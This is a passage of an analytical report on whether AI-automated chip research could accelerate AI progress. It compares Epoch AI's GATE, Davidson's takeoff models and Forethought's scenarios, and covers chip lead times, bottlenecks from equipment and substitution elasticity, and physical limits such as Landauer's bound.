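Here FLOP/$ means the number of operations per year that a dollar of hardware can perform. The simulation starts in 2025 with FLOP/$ at 10^18 and research spending at $100 billion a year, which makes FLOP/$ grow by 27.5% a year. "Room left" is the fraction remaining of the distance from the starting FLOP/$ to a ceiling, measured in orders of magnitude. The default ceiling is 10^23, five orders of magnitude above the start, so after a roughly 300-fold improvement half the room would be left, and the same research would produce half the growth it otherwise would.

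Epoch AI based the exponents on Davidson's r of 5.2 for GPUs and on a λ of 0.4 from research on Stockfish. Dividing 0.4 by 5.2 gives one exponent, 0.077. Since the input is money, Epoch AI then multiplied λ by 0.35, an estimate of how much research labour responds to spending, to get the other exponent, 0.14. The return per dollar is 0.14 ÷ 0.077, or about 1.8.

This conversion probably makes the default too pessimistic. Davidson had already measured research in inflation-adjusted dollars, so his estimate of 5.2 did not need converting from labour to money. As a result, *GATE* assumes a return to chip research that is about a third of his estimate. Its default return for software is even lower, at 0.44 doublings of efficiency per doubling of cumulative spending.

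The low exponent on spending has a stronger effect on timing. Doubling yearly research spending speeds up chip progress by only 10%, and a tenfold increase speeds it up by 38%. In Davidson's 2023 model, where the exponent λ is two-thirds, ten times the research input makes progress 4.6 times as fast. Users of *GATE* can set λ as high as 1, so the default is more a starting point for exploration than a considered forecast.

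The ceiling is also uncertain because it is based on an efficiency limit for 4-bit arithmetic, while the starting value is based on 16-bit arithmetic. To calculate the ceiling, Epoch AI multiplied the greatest energy efficiency it expects from today's kind of chip by the energy a dollar might buy if electricity fell to a cent per kilowatt-hour, then spread the total over ten years. The starting value comes from NVIDIA's H100, which performs about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Using Epoch AI's own 16-bit limit would put the ceiling nearer 10^22, four orders of magnitude above the starting value instead of five. That is still within the range Epoch AI considers, 10^21 to 10^25.

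*GATE* explains spending on chip research more carefully than the other models do. At each moment, an imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital. The planner aims to maximise people's welfare over time, and in the basic version knows how the future will unfold. If AI will soon be very valuable, the planner starts spending on hardware research early. Davidson's 2023 model has no comparable planner, and the 2025 version of the network model takes the division of resources as given.

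No real economy has such a planner. A chip company keeps only part of the benefit of its discoveries, so it has less reason to invest than society does. Epoch AI's model has an optional setting for this, and another for investors who are unsure how much computation is needed for automation and learn as they go. Both settings tend to reduce early investment.

The larger difference from the 2026 model is that *GATE* has no f_H, so AI improves chips only through the economic feedback loop. An AI system that replaced a thousand chip engineers at a hundredth of their cost would speed up chip research only through its effect on the economy's total output, because the equation measures research input in dollars, not in the work those dollars buy. Epoch AI accepts this to keep the model simple, and argues that money becomes a better measure of research input as AI takes over from people. It is better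 in that money can buy AI labour as easily as human labour, but *GATE* leaves out the fall in the price of that labour, which is central to the chip technology loop.

### Models that leave hardware research out

Many analyses of an intelligence explosion hold the supply of computation constant. Forethought does so to find out whether software progress could accelerate without more or better hardware.

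This is a reasonable way to study the software loop, and Forethought acknowledges that hardware would not really stand still. Other forecasts take hardware progress from an outside trend, as Cotra's did in 2020. The difference between the two is easiest to see when r_S is exactly 1 and AI does all software research. AI labour is proportional to *S* × *H*, and software's diminishing returns cancel the *S*. What remains is a very simple rule:

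**growth rate of *S* = constant × *H***

If chips don't improve, software grows at a constant rate. If chips improve by 37% a year, a figure taken from a forecast, the growth rate of software also rises by 37% a year. Software then grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. If AI does any part of chip research, however small, chip progress also depends on software, and growth becomes explosive, meaning that software becomes infinite in a finite time.

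The table gives a rough calculation of the effect. It assumes that software efficiency doubles every six months at first, which is Forethought's estimate of the recent pace, and that human chip research grows by about 6% a year, enough to keep FLOP/$ growing at 37% without AI. It also assumes that the number of chips is fixed, that there is no parallelisation penalty, and that new designs take effect at once. The last column shows how long software takes to improve by a factor of 10^12, about the most that Forethought thinks possible.

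| How the model treats chips | Software progress | Time to a 10^12-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP/$ never changes | Steady | 20 years |
| FLOP/$ follows an outside forecast of 37% a year | Accelerates but never becomes infinite | 6.3 years |
| AI does 5% of chip research | Explosive | 5.3 years |
| AI does 20% of chip research | Explosive | 3.2 years |

Holding chips fixed adds by far the most time. Replacing the outside forecast with a chip loop at 5% automation gives the growth a completely different mathematical form but shortens the time by only a year. At 20% automation, the loop halves the time. A forecaster who expects AI to do little chip research before software approaches its limits can therefore use an outside trend without much error. The loop would also save less time in reality, because new chips take time to make.

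The error is larger when software returns are poor. If r_S is 0.7, chips are fixed and the first doubling takes one month, Forethought calculates that each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Software still becomes about 30 times as good in the first year, but progress keeps slowing. In a software-only model, this is a failed explosion. Under the two-loop condition, AI would need to do just over 6% of chip research for the two loops together to produce an explosion.

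An outside forecast also depends on an unstated assumption about human researchers. At an r of 5, chips can keep improving by 37% a year only if cumulative research keeps growing by about 6% a year. If chip firms stopped expanding because they expected AI to take over the work, progress would fall below the forecast until the AI arrived. Progress would exceed the forecast if firms hired faster during a boom. A model with a hardware research sector can represent both cases.

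### Forethought's odds for the two loops

Forethought puts the chance that progress accelerates after full automation at about 75% for software and chip technology together, compared with 50% for software alone and 65% for chip technology alone.

Forethought's combined estimate of 75% is lower than it would be if the two loops were independent. Chances of 50% and 65% would then give an 82.5% probability that at least one accelerates, and the possibility that the loops succeed together where each fails alone would raise it further. The lower estimate implies that Forethought expects the loops to succeed or fail for many of the same reasons. That is sensible, because AI that is poor at research would disappoint in both fields, and severe crowding in one kind of research would make severe crowding in the other more likely.

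On Forethought's numbers, adding the chip loop to the software loop raises the chance of acceleration by 25 percentage points, while adding the software loop to the chip loop raises it by only 10. The chip loop also lets AI progress go further. Forethought estimates that software could improve effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude before it approaches physical limits, and that chip technology would add another six. It calls all these figures very rough.

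## How long does better chip technology take to reach AI, and which loop moves first?

Going from the first sketches of a new chip to an AI model trained on it takes perhaps two years, and a new manufacturing process can take several years longer. Software improvements can reach AI within months, so Forethought expects AI to speed up software first. In that case, chip research would matter most if software progress fades early.

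### From an idea to a trained model

Suppose an engineer, or an AI doing the engineer's job, finds a better way to move data between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units. The design team writes the new logic as code and verifies it in simulation. It then does the physical design, which sets the position of every circuit and wire. Rosa Del Mar (2026), in a briefing that covers the chip start-up MatX, puts logic design and verification at roughly 9 to 15 months. The figure is secondhand, so it is only a rough guide.

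The designer sends the finished files to a factory, which makes the masks, the patterned plates that a lithography machine uses to print each layer of the chip. Engineers then test the first working samples, known as first silicon. If they find a serious fault, they may have to correct the design, order new masks and wait for another batch. According to Forethought, once the design works, the factory still needs many months to print a large stock of chips. Manufacturers also package each AI chip with memory chips, so a shortage of memory or packaging capacity can delay finished processors.

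Companies then have to install the chips. Using data up to mid-2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company waits about half a year for an order of tens of thousands of GPUs. A new data centre for hundreds of thousands usually takes one to two years to build. But xAI built its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days, so shorter times are physically possible. Training a new leading model on the chips adds about three months.

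If design takes 12 months, manufacturing and installation take nine, and training takes three, the whole process lasts two years. AI that could design the chip instantly would only halve that.

Some engineers expect design to get much faster. In *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, Chen (2026), a senior architect at the chip company Tenstorrent, predicts that many chip projects will soon take six to nine months instead of several years. Chen reports that design problems that used to take weeks or even a full quarter to fix can now often be fixed in days. The post gives no data. Chen also expects faster design to expose limits in manufacturing sooner.

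### New designs and new manufacturing processes

The wait depends heavily on whether the factory has to change. A designer such as NVIDIA can often have a new design printed on existing production lines without delay. A new manufacturing process may need different machines, which the manufacturer has to order, install and adjust until most of the chips work.

| Improvement | What has to happen before volume production | Approximate wait |
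|---|---|---|
| New design on an existing process | The factory makes new masks | Often little or none |
| New process in an existing factory | The factory installs and adjusts new machines | 2 years |
| New process that needs a new factory | Builders also obtain permits and construct the factory | 4–5 years |
| New kind of lithography machine | The toolmaker also has to build the machine | More than 2 years |

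Epoch AI's estimates of two years and four to five years are for expanding production with machines that ASML already sells. Delivery takes 12 to 18 months of the two years. A newly invented ASML machine would take longer, because ASML would first have to build it and its suppliers might need new factories.

US chip factories built between 2010 and 2020 took about two and a half years to construct, and Epoch AI adds time for permits and other preparation. Better engineering would do little to shorten the permit process, although a government that wanted factories sooner could speed it up.

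### Replacing the installed chips

Even after a better chip goes on sale, most AI still runs on older ones. Suppose the world has four million AI chips, factories make one million a year, and each chip lasts four years. Designers then double the performance of new chips. After one year, three million old chips and one million new ones do as much work as five million old chips. Total compute has therefore risen by only 25%, and it takes four years to double because the old chips are replaced gradually.

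The improvement raises total compute faster during a boom, because a larger share of the chips is new. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute grew about 2.2-fold a year up to mid-2025. The table compares the example above with a stock that grows at that pace, assuming for simplicity that nobody retires old chips in the second case. Each figure is total compute relative to what it would have been without the improvement.

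| Years after the better chip goes on sale | Constant number of chips | Stock growing 2.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.79 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.96 |

In the boom, the improvement delivers more than half of its eventual benefit in the first year. The chip technology loop is therefore slower on its own, when factories make the same number of chips every year, than when production is also growing.

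The largest training run can use better chips before the whole stock turns over, because one developer can buy the newest chips and put them together. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the realistic maximum for a single run at about 10% of the world's compute. In the example with a constant number of chips, that would be 250,000 new chips after one year, or a quarter of the year's production. Better chips can therefore make the most advanced AI more capable well before they greatly increase the number of AI researchers that the world can run.

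### How the models treat the delay

The Full Takeoff Model includes an optional delay between a chip's design and its release. Davidson's best guess for this delay is one year, within a range from zero to two and a half years. The delay is zero when existing production lines can print the new design, and two and a half years is his estimate of the time needed to build a factory. He explained the one year as an average over improvements that do and don't need new factories. An average of one year implies that two-fifths of improvements need a new factory, if the others have no delay.

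This average is sensitive to how long factories take to build. Using Epoch AI's figure of four to five years instead of two and a half, and keeping the two-fifths share, gives an average delay of about 1.8 years. Davidson agreed that the delay could be longer if toolmakers also had to build factories, and that longer delays would make software more important relative to hardware. In the model, even after the delay, a new chip must be produced for months or years before it supplies a large share of the world's compute.

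A fixed delay matters more as research speeds up. If FLOP/$ rises 37% a year, a one-year delay means that the newest designs are about 1.4 times as good as the chips on sale. If FLOP/$ instead doubled every 0.3 years, the newest designs would be ten times as good, and AI would not yet have the compute from research it had already done. This is why Davidson considers whether chip progress can accelerate by itself a less important question than whether software progress can.

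The 2026 network model by Davidson and colleagues has no such delay in its basic equations, where current chip quality affects the current pace of research. This is one reason its simulated dates are probably too early.

The earlier example can be used to estimate the size of the error roughly. In that example, AI does all software research and 20% of chip research, and software improves by a factor of 10^12 in 3.2 years. If every chip improvement takes an extra year to reach the installed chips, the same software progress takes about 4.5 years. It took 6.3 years when chips followed an outside trend of 37% a year, so a one-year delay removes about two-fifths of the time that the chip loop saved. The loss would be larger if the calculation also included the gradual replacement of old chips.

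### Why software research probably comes first

Forethought gives several reasons why software would come first, then chip technology, then chip production. AI developers can record their own work and use it as training data, and they know their own workflows well enough to rebuild them around AI. They also have more reason to automate software research, because they see the benefits sooner.

Chip research is harder to automate for several reasons. Much of the knowledge belongs to specialists who pass it on to apprentices and don't work at AI developers. The tasks are more varied, and an AI sometimes needs a physical experiment to find out whether it has done one well. Chip production also needs robots, which have improved relatively slowly.

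These reasons apply much better to manufacturing processes than to logic design, which engineers write as code and test in simulation. AI may become able to do much of logic design at about the same time as most software engineering. Physical design may take longer, since Rosa Del Mar reports that it depends on interactive graphical tools and that there is no clear way to speed it up similarly. Forethought's order is therefore more convincing for chip technology as a whole than for each task within it.

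Even if AI automated software and chip research on the same day, software would probably improve first. A developer can train a new model in about three months and apply some improvements to an existing model much faster.

Suppose software then improved a millionfold in six months, or about 20 doublings. In the example with four million chips, factories would replace an eighth of them in that time. Even if the new chips were ten times as good and available from the first day, total compute would only about double. Nearly all the progress would come from software, running mostly on chips that people had designed before the explosion began.

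Chip research is more likely to contribute if AI automates it gradually. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson suggests that AI might do a significant fraction of chip research years before it can do all cognitive work, and might also help factories produce more chips. Physical compute could then be growing very quickly by the time full automation arrives. But he also considers that if companies are slow enough to use earlier AI systems, full automation could arrive before those systems have improved hardware much.

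How much automated chip research affects takeoff depends largely on whether takeoff lasts longer than the delay before AI can use the improved chips. In Davidson's 2023 simulations, AI took a median of 4.3 years to go from automating 20% of research tasks to automating all of them. With a delay of one or two years, chip improvements from the first half of that period could still affect the second half. If the same transition took one year, almost none of the improvements would reach AI before it ended.

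### If software progress fades

Even if the software loop moves first, the chip loop could matter more in the end. If software research runs short of easy improvements or of computation for experiments, AI progress slows until more or better chips arrive. The AI developed before the slowdown could then work on chips, with far more research ability than the chip industry has today. Chip research would determine when, and perhaps whether, progress picked up again.

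Better AI may also shorten the delays. Forethought expects AI developers to pursue the quickest improvements first and move to slower ones as those run out. After software, they would favour new chip designs that existing factories can print and look for faster ways to build factories. Forethought also argues that the slowest kinds of research, such as basic materials science, need not limit overall progress, because they account for only a small part of recent progress in chips. That argument is weaker for a long takeoff, in which designers may use up the improvements available on existing processes.

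Epoch AI is less optimistic about lead times, at least for the next few years. It estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. Buying more GPUs is enough at first, but larger expansions need new data centres, then power plants and eventually chip factories. If the trend up to mid-2025 continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to push that back to about 2035.

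This forecast mainly concerns the number of chips. Better chips could avoid some of the delay, because chips that do more work for the same power give a developer more computation from the same building. Some delay would remain if making them required a new manufacturing process. Epoch AI accepts that robots and AI-assisted planning could shorten lead times, but calls this very speculative and doubts they would shorten enough to prevent a slowdown.

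No known physical law requires the current delays. Forethought points out that fruit flies can double within days, and each new fly has a brain, so nature can copy computing hardware far faster than chip factories do. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and making a flexible computer may take longer. The comparison is also weak evidence of how quickly today's industry could change, because the industry would have to use its present factories to build their replacements.

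### Forethought's three scenarios

Forethought combines these delays with different assumptions about the strength of the loops to describe three futures that it considers fairly plausible.

In the gradual scenario, software and chip technology together are too weak to make progress accelerate. AI and robots also have to expand chip production, so AI progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and speeds up as they build more factories. Effective compute eventually doubles in months or less, because chip production has so much room to grow. By Forethought's estimates, this scenario is less likely than the others, because there is a 75% chance that software and chip technology together are enough to make progress accelerate.

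The bumpy scenario begins with a rapid software explosion that slows after about a thousandfold improvement. Progress picks up again later as AI improves chips and expands their production. If today's lead times still applied, new chip designs made with existing processes could reach AI within a year or two, new processes in upgraded factories would take longer, and new factories would come last. During the slowdown, governments and companies might conclude that the explosion was over even though the research for a second one was already under way.

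In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a million-fold within months. The resulting AI finds ways to cut the delays in making chips and building factories, so hardware progress speeds up before software progress has noticeably slowed. Besides designing good chips, AI would have only months to shorten work that currently takes years, and it would have to use factories and supply chains that people built for a much slower pace.

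Forethought thinks the gradual and bumpy scenarios have received too little attention. In both, AI becomes far more capable than people only after long delays and a large industrial expansion, so chip factory owners and the governments that regulate them have more time to influence what happens.

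## What could stall automated chip research?

Chip progress could stop accelerating because people still have to do some of the research, laboratories run short of equipment, or chips approach physical limits. With r near 5, none of these seems likely to prevent an acceleration from starting, but together they could end it once chips are a few hundred times as good as today's. If nobody finds a successor to today's transistors, it could end before chips are 20 times as good.

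### Tasks that AI can't do

The f × r test assumes that extra AI labour never becomes less useful. In practice, a task left to people can be what economists call a weak link, which holds back the whole process however well everything else goes.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how serious this problem is. Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks, and AI and people each divide their time evenly among their own tasks. The "response" is the percentage by which total research labour rises when AI labour rises by 1%. The standard equation for combining tasks gives:

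**response ÷ (1 − response) = (f ÷ (1 − f))^(1/σ) ÷ (AI labour ÷ human labour)^((1 − σ)/σ)**

If σ is 1, the response equals f however much AI labour there is, and the f × r test covers this case. If σ is below 1, the response shrinks as AI labour becomes more plentiful. The chip loop then accelerates only while the response times r is above 1.

If σ = 0.5 and AI does half of the tasks, the response is 0.50 when AI and people supply equal amounts of labour. With r at 5, the product of r and the response is 2.5, so chip progress accelerates. If AI labour then grows tenfold while nothing else changes, the response drops to 0.09 and the product to 0.45. Acceleration would stop once AI labour had grown fourfold, when the product reaches 1. After the tenfold growth, AI would have to do about 76% of the tasks to restore the response to 0.50, and about 61% to bring the product back above 1.

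The response falls because a task matters less once plenty of it is being done. The *Takeoff speeds report* compares this to the wider economy, where agriculture's share of output has shrunk as machines took over the work, while the shares of education and healthcare, which are harder to automate, have grown.

The result depends heavily on σ. Davidson's 2023 guess was two-thirds. At that value, the same tenfold rise in AI labour leaves the response at 0.24 and the product at 1.2, still just above the break-even value of 1. The table shows the share of tasks AI must do to keep the product above 1 when r is 5.

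| AI labour relative to human labour | Share needed if σ = 0.5 | Share needed if σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 28% |
| 10 times | 61% | 46% |
| 100 times | 83% | 65% |
| 1,000 times | 94% | 80% |
| 10,000 times | 98% | 89% |

If AI got stuck at 95% of the tasks, the chip loop in the bottom row would therefore fail at the lower elasticity and pass at the higher one. With so much AI labour available, the result depends on how many tasks people still have to do.

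Bottlenecks don't overturn the 2026 result of Davidson and colleagues if automation advances fast enough. By the equation above, to keep the response constant, the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks has to grow at least 1 − σ times as fast as the ratio of AI labour to human labour. With σ at 0.5, if AI labour doubles every year relative to human labour, the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks has to rise by 41% a year. If AI starts out doing half of the tasks, it would need to do 85% of them after five years and 97% after ten.

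Davidson's 2023 model easily meets this requirement over takeoff as a whole, since AI goes from 20% to 100% of tasks as effective compute rises 10,000-fold. If AI labour rose by the same factor, AI would have to reach 84% of tasks to keep the response constant with σ at two-thirds, or 96% with σ at 0.5. The model may not meet the requirement at every step, because each tenfold rise in effective compute unlocks fewer tasks early on than later. The optimistic result depends on Davidson's assumption that no cognitive task stays out of AI's reach for long, and anyone who doubts this assumption has good reason to doubt the acceleration.

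People could also reorganise research to avoid the weak link. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that there may be several routes to better AI software, and that researchers need only one without a serious bottleneck. Chip firms also have some choice of route. If AI can't learn the adjustments that make a new manufacturing process reliable, it can work on chip architecture instead, where it might do nearly everything. But architecture alone can improve chips only so far, and further progress would eventually need a better manufacturing process.

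### Experiments on real silicon

Even if AI did all the thinking, answering some questions about chips would still require making something and measuring it. Logic design needs the least physical testing, since engineers mainly need real chips to confirm that the finished design works.

Manufacturing research depends heavily on physical experiments. To develop a new process, engineers send test wafers through a production line, vary the steps, and inspect the results with microscopes and electrical tests. Researchers who want to use a new material in transistors have to make samples and stress them to find out how they age. A toolmaker can simulate a new lithography machine for years, but it eventually has to build one.

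Davidson had no direct figure for what chip laboratories spend on equipment. He used a share of 30%, taken from research in general, which would be about $21 billion of the roughly $70 billion a year that the semiconductor industry was then spending on research. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the industry's capital spending at about $130 billion a year and its revenue at $550 billion, so an industry that expected large profits from AI could afford to double its laboratory equipment. Getting the machines quickly would be harder, because research lines need many of the same specialised tools as factories, and factories would be expanding too.

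Firms have added equipment quickly when demand was strong. TSMC's capital spending grew about 35% a year between 2018 and 2022. Most of that spending went into production, but a company can use part of a production line for experiments if it is willing to sell fewer chips.

Simulation replaces physical tests best where engineers already understand the materials. At very small scales, many difficulties come from chance. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* mentions flaws in the light-sensitive coating that records a circuit pattern, and random variation in the photons that strike it. A simulation can estimate how often these effects will ruin a transistor only if it starts from good measurements, which engineers get from wafers.

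Better thinking can also make each experiment more useful. Suppose one test run in 20 leads to an improvement. If AI could predict results well enough to raise that to one in four, the same laboratory would make progress five times as fast. With perfect prediction, every run would succeed and progress would be 20 times as fast. To go faster still, researchers would need either more equipment or ideas that improve chips more per run.

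### The economists' case against a research explosion

Economists have estimated how well labour can substitute for capital such as machinery, mostly in ordinary production, and their results look bad for a research explosion. Forethought reports that estimates of the substitution parameter ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. If labour and capital have equal weights, unlimited labour with fixed capital could then raise output to between about 2 and 100 times its original level.

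Epoch AI applied this argument to software research, where the scarce capital is the computation for experiments. It cited an estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval that the elasticity of substitution in US manufacturing is 0.7, and argued that with a value like that, a software-only explosion would end after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Forethought calculated that at that elasticity, software progress could never be more than about six times as fast as today.

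For chips, the cap on speed is somewhat higher if equipment has a weight of only 30%, but the loop stops accelerating long before research reaches the cap. The table below applies the same equation to a chip loop in which AI does all the thinking while the number of chips and the amount of equipment never grow. It assumes that r is 5, that there is no parallelisation penalty and that new designs take effect at once. The starting pace is the pace of progress when AI provides as much thinking, relative to equipment, as people do now.

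| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed-up of research | Improvement in chips before acceleration ends | Peak pace of chip progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3-fold | 9-fold | 1.7 times the starting pace |
| 0.7 | 17-fold | 180-fold | 3.5 times |
| 0.79 | 100-fold | 5,000-fold | 8 times |
| 0.83 | 400-fold | 70,000-fold | 14 times |

The third row corresponds to Davidson's guess that hardware research could go about 100 times as fast without new equipment. Chip progress peaks at only eight times the starting pace, because improvements get harder to find as research speeds up. Even so, if FLOP/$ doubled every 21 months at the start, it would double in less than three months at the peak.

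With the manufacturing estimate of 0.7, progress accelerates until chips are 180 times as good but never reaches four times its starting pace, which an outside observer might not call an explosion.

### How well the reply to the economists fits chips

Forethought thinks the manufacturing estimates are too pessimistic for AI research. It estimates that ρ for software is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which means an elasticity above 0.83. Several of its reasons also apply to chips, but some of the most important don't.

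One reason is that the studies cover a narrow range. In a typical study, the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, but full automation could change it by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the equation over a range that wide. This limitation applies equally to chip research. It makes every row of the table uncertain, though it doesn't show which row is closest to the truth.

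The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI could be smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Forethought mentions a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Talent probably matters a lot in chip research too, since a good engineer learns more from each wafer. Faster thinking helps less, because each wafer still takes just as long to produce.

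Labour seems to replace capital more easily over long periods than short-run studies suggest. Charles Jones, whose growth model underlies the takeoff models, proposed in 2003 that this happens because firms gradually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Forethought argues that fast-thinking AI could reorganise software research in days or weeks. A chip laboratory could change its choice of experiments that quickly, but if the reorganisation needed different machines, the laboratory would have to wait for them.

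Of the arguments from software research, the one about the cost of experiments applies least well to chip research. More efficient algorithms let software researchers run more experiments on the same computers. A better chip makes simulation cheaper, but each test wafer still needs the same furnaces, lithography machines and measuring tools.

Forethought also finds some of the implied speed limits implausible. It thinks a huge supply of excellent AI researchers would speed up software progress more than tenfold, since they could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the system. It contrasts this with a washing machine factory, where unlimited thinking would help far less. Chip research probably lies between the two, because designers can do much of their work on computers, as software researchers do, but process engineers depend on a factory.

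Even for software, Forethought gives only a 10–40% chance of an explosion that raises effective compute by at least five orders of magnitude within a year without more hardware. If chip research depends more on physical inputs than software research does, its elasticity should be lower than Forethought's preferred value for software. Davidson's implied value of 0.79 is lower, but it is closer to the software range than to the manufacturing estimate, so it looks high for research on manufacturing processes.

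The table also holds equipment fixed, though real laboratories would buy more. Once equipment is what limits research, research input grows about as fast as equipment does. If equipment grew at the 17% a year that Davidson expects during an AI boom, FLOP/$ could eventually double about every ten months. A shortage of equipment would end the acceleration, but chips could still improve about twice as fast as they do now. For equipment to grow much faster than 17% a year, AI and robots would probably have to build it, and that process is part of the chip production loop.

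### The energy needed to erase a bit

Physics also limits how much computation a joule of energy can do. When a circuit erases a bit, two possible states, 0 and 1, become one, and the circuit has to give off at least a small amount of heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum:

**minimum energy per erased bit = *k* × *T* × ln 2**

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures.

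In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use this to calculate a ceiling on the energy efficiency of AI chips. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and produces one, so it discards eight bits. They round this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10^13, which leaves room for a roughly three-million-fold improvement, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. Forethought usually gives the figure as about six orders of magnitude, or 20 doublings.

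The allowance for intermediate steps looks small. A conventional multiplier for 8-bit numbers contains hundreds of logic gates, and most gates discard information. If each operation erased 300 bits instead of ten, the room for improvement would shrink to about five orders of magnitude, or 17 doublings. A circuit working very close to Landauer's limit would also make frequent errors, because random thermal motion could flip its bits.

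Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run each step backwards, so it could in principle use less energy. Davidson and colleagues consider this conceivable but leave it out of their estimate.

They also measure energy efficiency, whereas the takeoff models use FLOP/$. A chip can become cheaper to make without using less power, so FLOP/$ could improve somewhat further than operations per joule, but only until electricity became the main cost of computation.

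### The nearer limits of today's transistors

Today's kind of chip will reach other physical limits long before Landauer's limit. A transistor is a switch, and at a few atoms across it stops switching properly. Electrons leak through it even when it is off, an effect called quantum tunnelling, and thermal noise makes "on" harder to tell from "off". Epoch AI found published estimates of the smallest workable size ranging from about 0.7 to 3 nanometres.

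To forecast when this would matter, Epoch AI fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Transistor size and the number of cores, the units that calculate in parallel, explained almost all of the progress in performance. Epoch AI then extended both trends until they reached a limit. In the median case, transistors would stop shrinking in about 2030, but designers could keep adding cores until about 2033 by building each from fewer transistors. The model predicted that performance would plateau starting between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second.

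That forecast is now mainly of historical interest, and it covers only one route to better chips. It is based on 32-bit operations and leaves out the specialised circuits that AI chips use for most of their work. NVIDIA's H100 has already reached the top of the predicted range when using such circuits with 16-bit numbers. The forecast also leaves out stacking transistors in layers. It is still a useful warning that a source of chip progress that lasted decades may be close to its end.

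Davidson and colleagues rely on a separate Epoch AI estimate that the overall energy efficiency of today's kind of chip could rise another 200-fold, which they round to two orders of magnitude, or about seven doublings. Epoch AI also cites two other estimates. Veedrac suggests that transistor density could rise 20- to 100-fold, depending partly on whether stacking works. Cotra estimated in 2020 that the price of computation would level off after about a million-fold improvement.

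| Estimate | What it measures | Room for improvement | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veedrac (2021) | Transistor density | 20- to 100-fold | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, today's kind of chip | Energy efficiency | 200-fold | 7–8 |
| *GATE* default | FLOP/$ | 100,000-fold from 2025 | 17 |
| Cotra (2020) | FLOP/$ | Million-fold from 2020 | 20 |
| Davidson and colleagues, Landauer's limit | Energy efficiency | 3-million-fold | 21 |

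The first two estimates concern improvements to chips that engineers already know how to make. The others allow for much more improvement, but most of the extra gains would probably require replacing today's transistors with something else.

At the recent pace of one doubling every 21 months, seven doublings take about 12 years and 20 take 35 years. A successful chip loop would use up the remaining room for improvement much sooner, and would then depend on a new kind of chip. If AI did all the research, r stayed at 5 and new designs took effect at once, the first seven doublings would take about four years.

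### How a ceiling weakens the loop

In the Full Takeoff Model, r falls steadily to zero as chips approach the ceiling. If r starts at 5 and chips can still improve by six orders of magnitude, each tenfold improvement lowers r by about 0.8. If they can improve by only two, each tenfold improvement lowers r by 2.5.

The fall in r slows progress slightly at first and severely near the end. With room for 20 doublings, the first 10 take 2.8 doublings of cumulative research, compared with 2 if r never fell. The first 18 take 9.2 doublings instead of 3.6, which means cumulative research must grow 590-fold rather than 12-fold.

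Davidson did not investigate how long today's chips can keep improving or what might replace them. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he gave three reasons for extrapolating from the past anyway. Improvements already get harder to find in his equation as chips get better, the falling r makes them harder still, and progress might be faster with a new kind of chip than with today's. The last point is fair, but his r is based on decades of improvement to integrated circuits, which provides little evidence about how much research replacing them would take.

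The ceiling hardly affects Davidson's results if it is at least 10^25 FLOP/$. His report assumes that renting a GPU for an hour costs a dollar and provides about 4 × 10^17 FLOP. A ceiling six orders of magnitude above that would be 4 × 10^23 FLOP/$, well below 10^25, and the default in *GATE* is even lower. His finding therefore doesn't show whether the ceilings that later researchers prefer would slow takeoff.

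### When the obstacles combine

Together, the obstacles would stall chip research sooner than any one of them would alone. If the amount of equipment stays fixed, with Davidson's elasticity of 0.79, and r falls from 5 towards zero over six orders of magnitude of chip improvement, the chip loop drops below break-even once chips are about 300 times as good, compared with 5,000 times if equipment were the only obstacle. If chips have just two orders of magnitude left, it drops below break-even after about a 17-fold improvement. Any tasks that AI couldn't do would make this happen sooner.

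The obstacles may also make one another worse. AI can do much of the research by computer while designers can still find better ways to use existing transistors. As those improvements run out, progress depends more on new materials and devices, which need the most physical testing. Equipment might then account for more than 30% of the work at the same time as r falls.

Rapid software progress would help with the thinking but not the equipment. With the same elasticity and a thousand times as much thinking as today, another 1% of thinking would raise research input by only 0.28%, compared with 0.7% at the start. After a millionfold increase, research would be about 80 times as fast as with today's amount of thinking, close to the 100-fold maximum. Chip firms would then gain very little from still better AI researchers until they had more laboratories.

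## How much of chip research do AI systems do today?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that firms hand over less than 20% of hardware research to AI, though it doesn't give a precise value for f_H, the automated share of this research. AI agents can now design small chips by themselves, and Google has put AI-designed circuits into its AI chips. However, most published results measure how well or how fast AI does one step of chip design, and few concern manufacturing research.

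### Time saved, code written and blocks designed

In the models, f_H determines how strongly research responds to extra AI labour. If f_H is 20% and nothing else changes, doubling AI labour raises research effort by about 15%. Chip firms and their suppliers tend to publish other figures, such as the time AI saves, the amount of code it writes or the number of blocks (the sections engineers divide a chip into) it designs. These figures can differ greatly from f_H.

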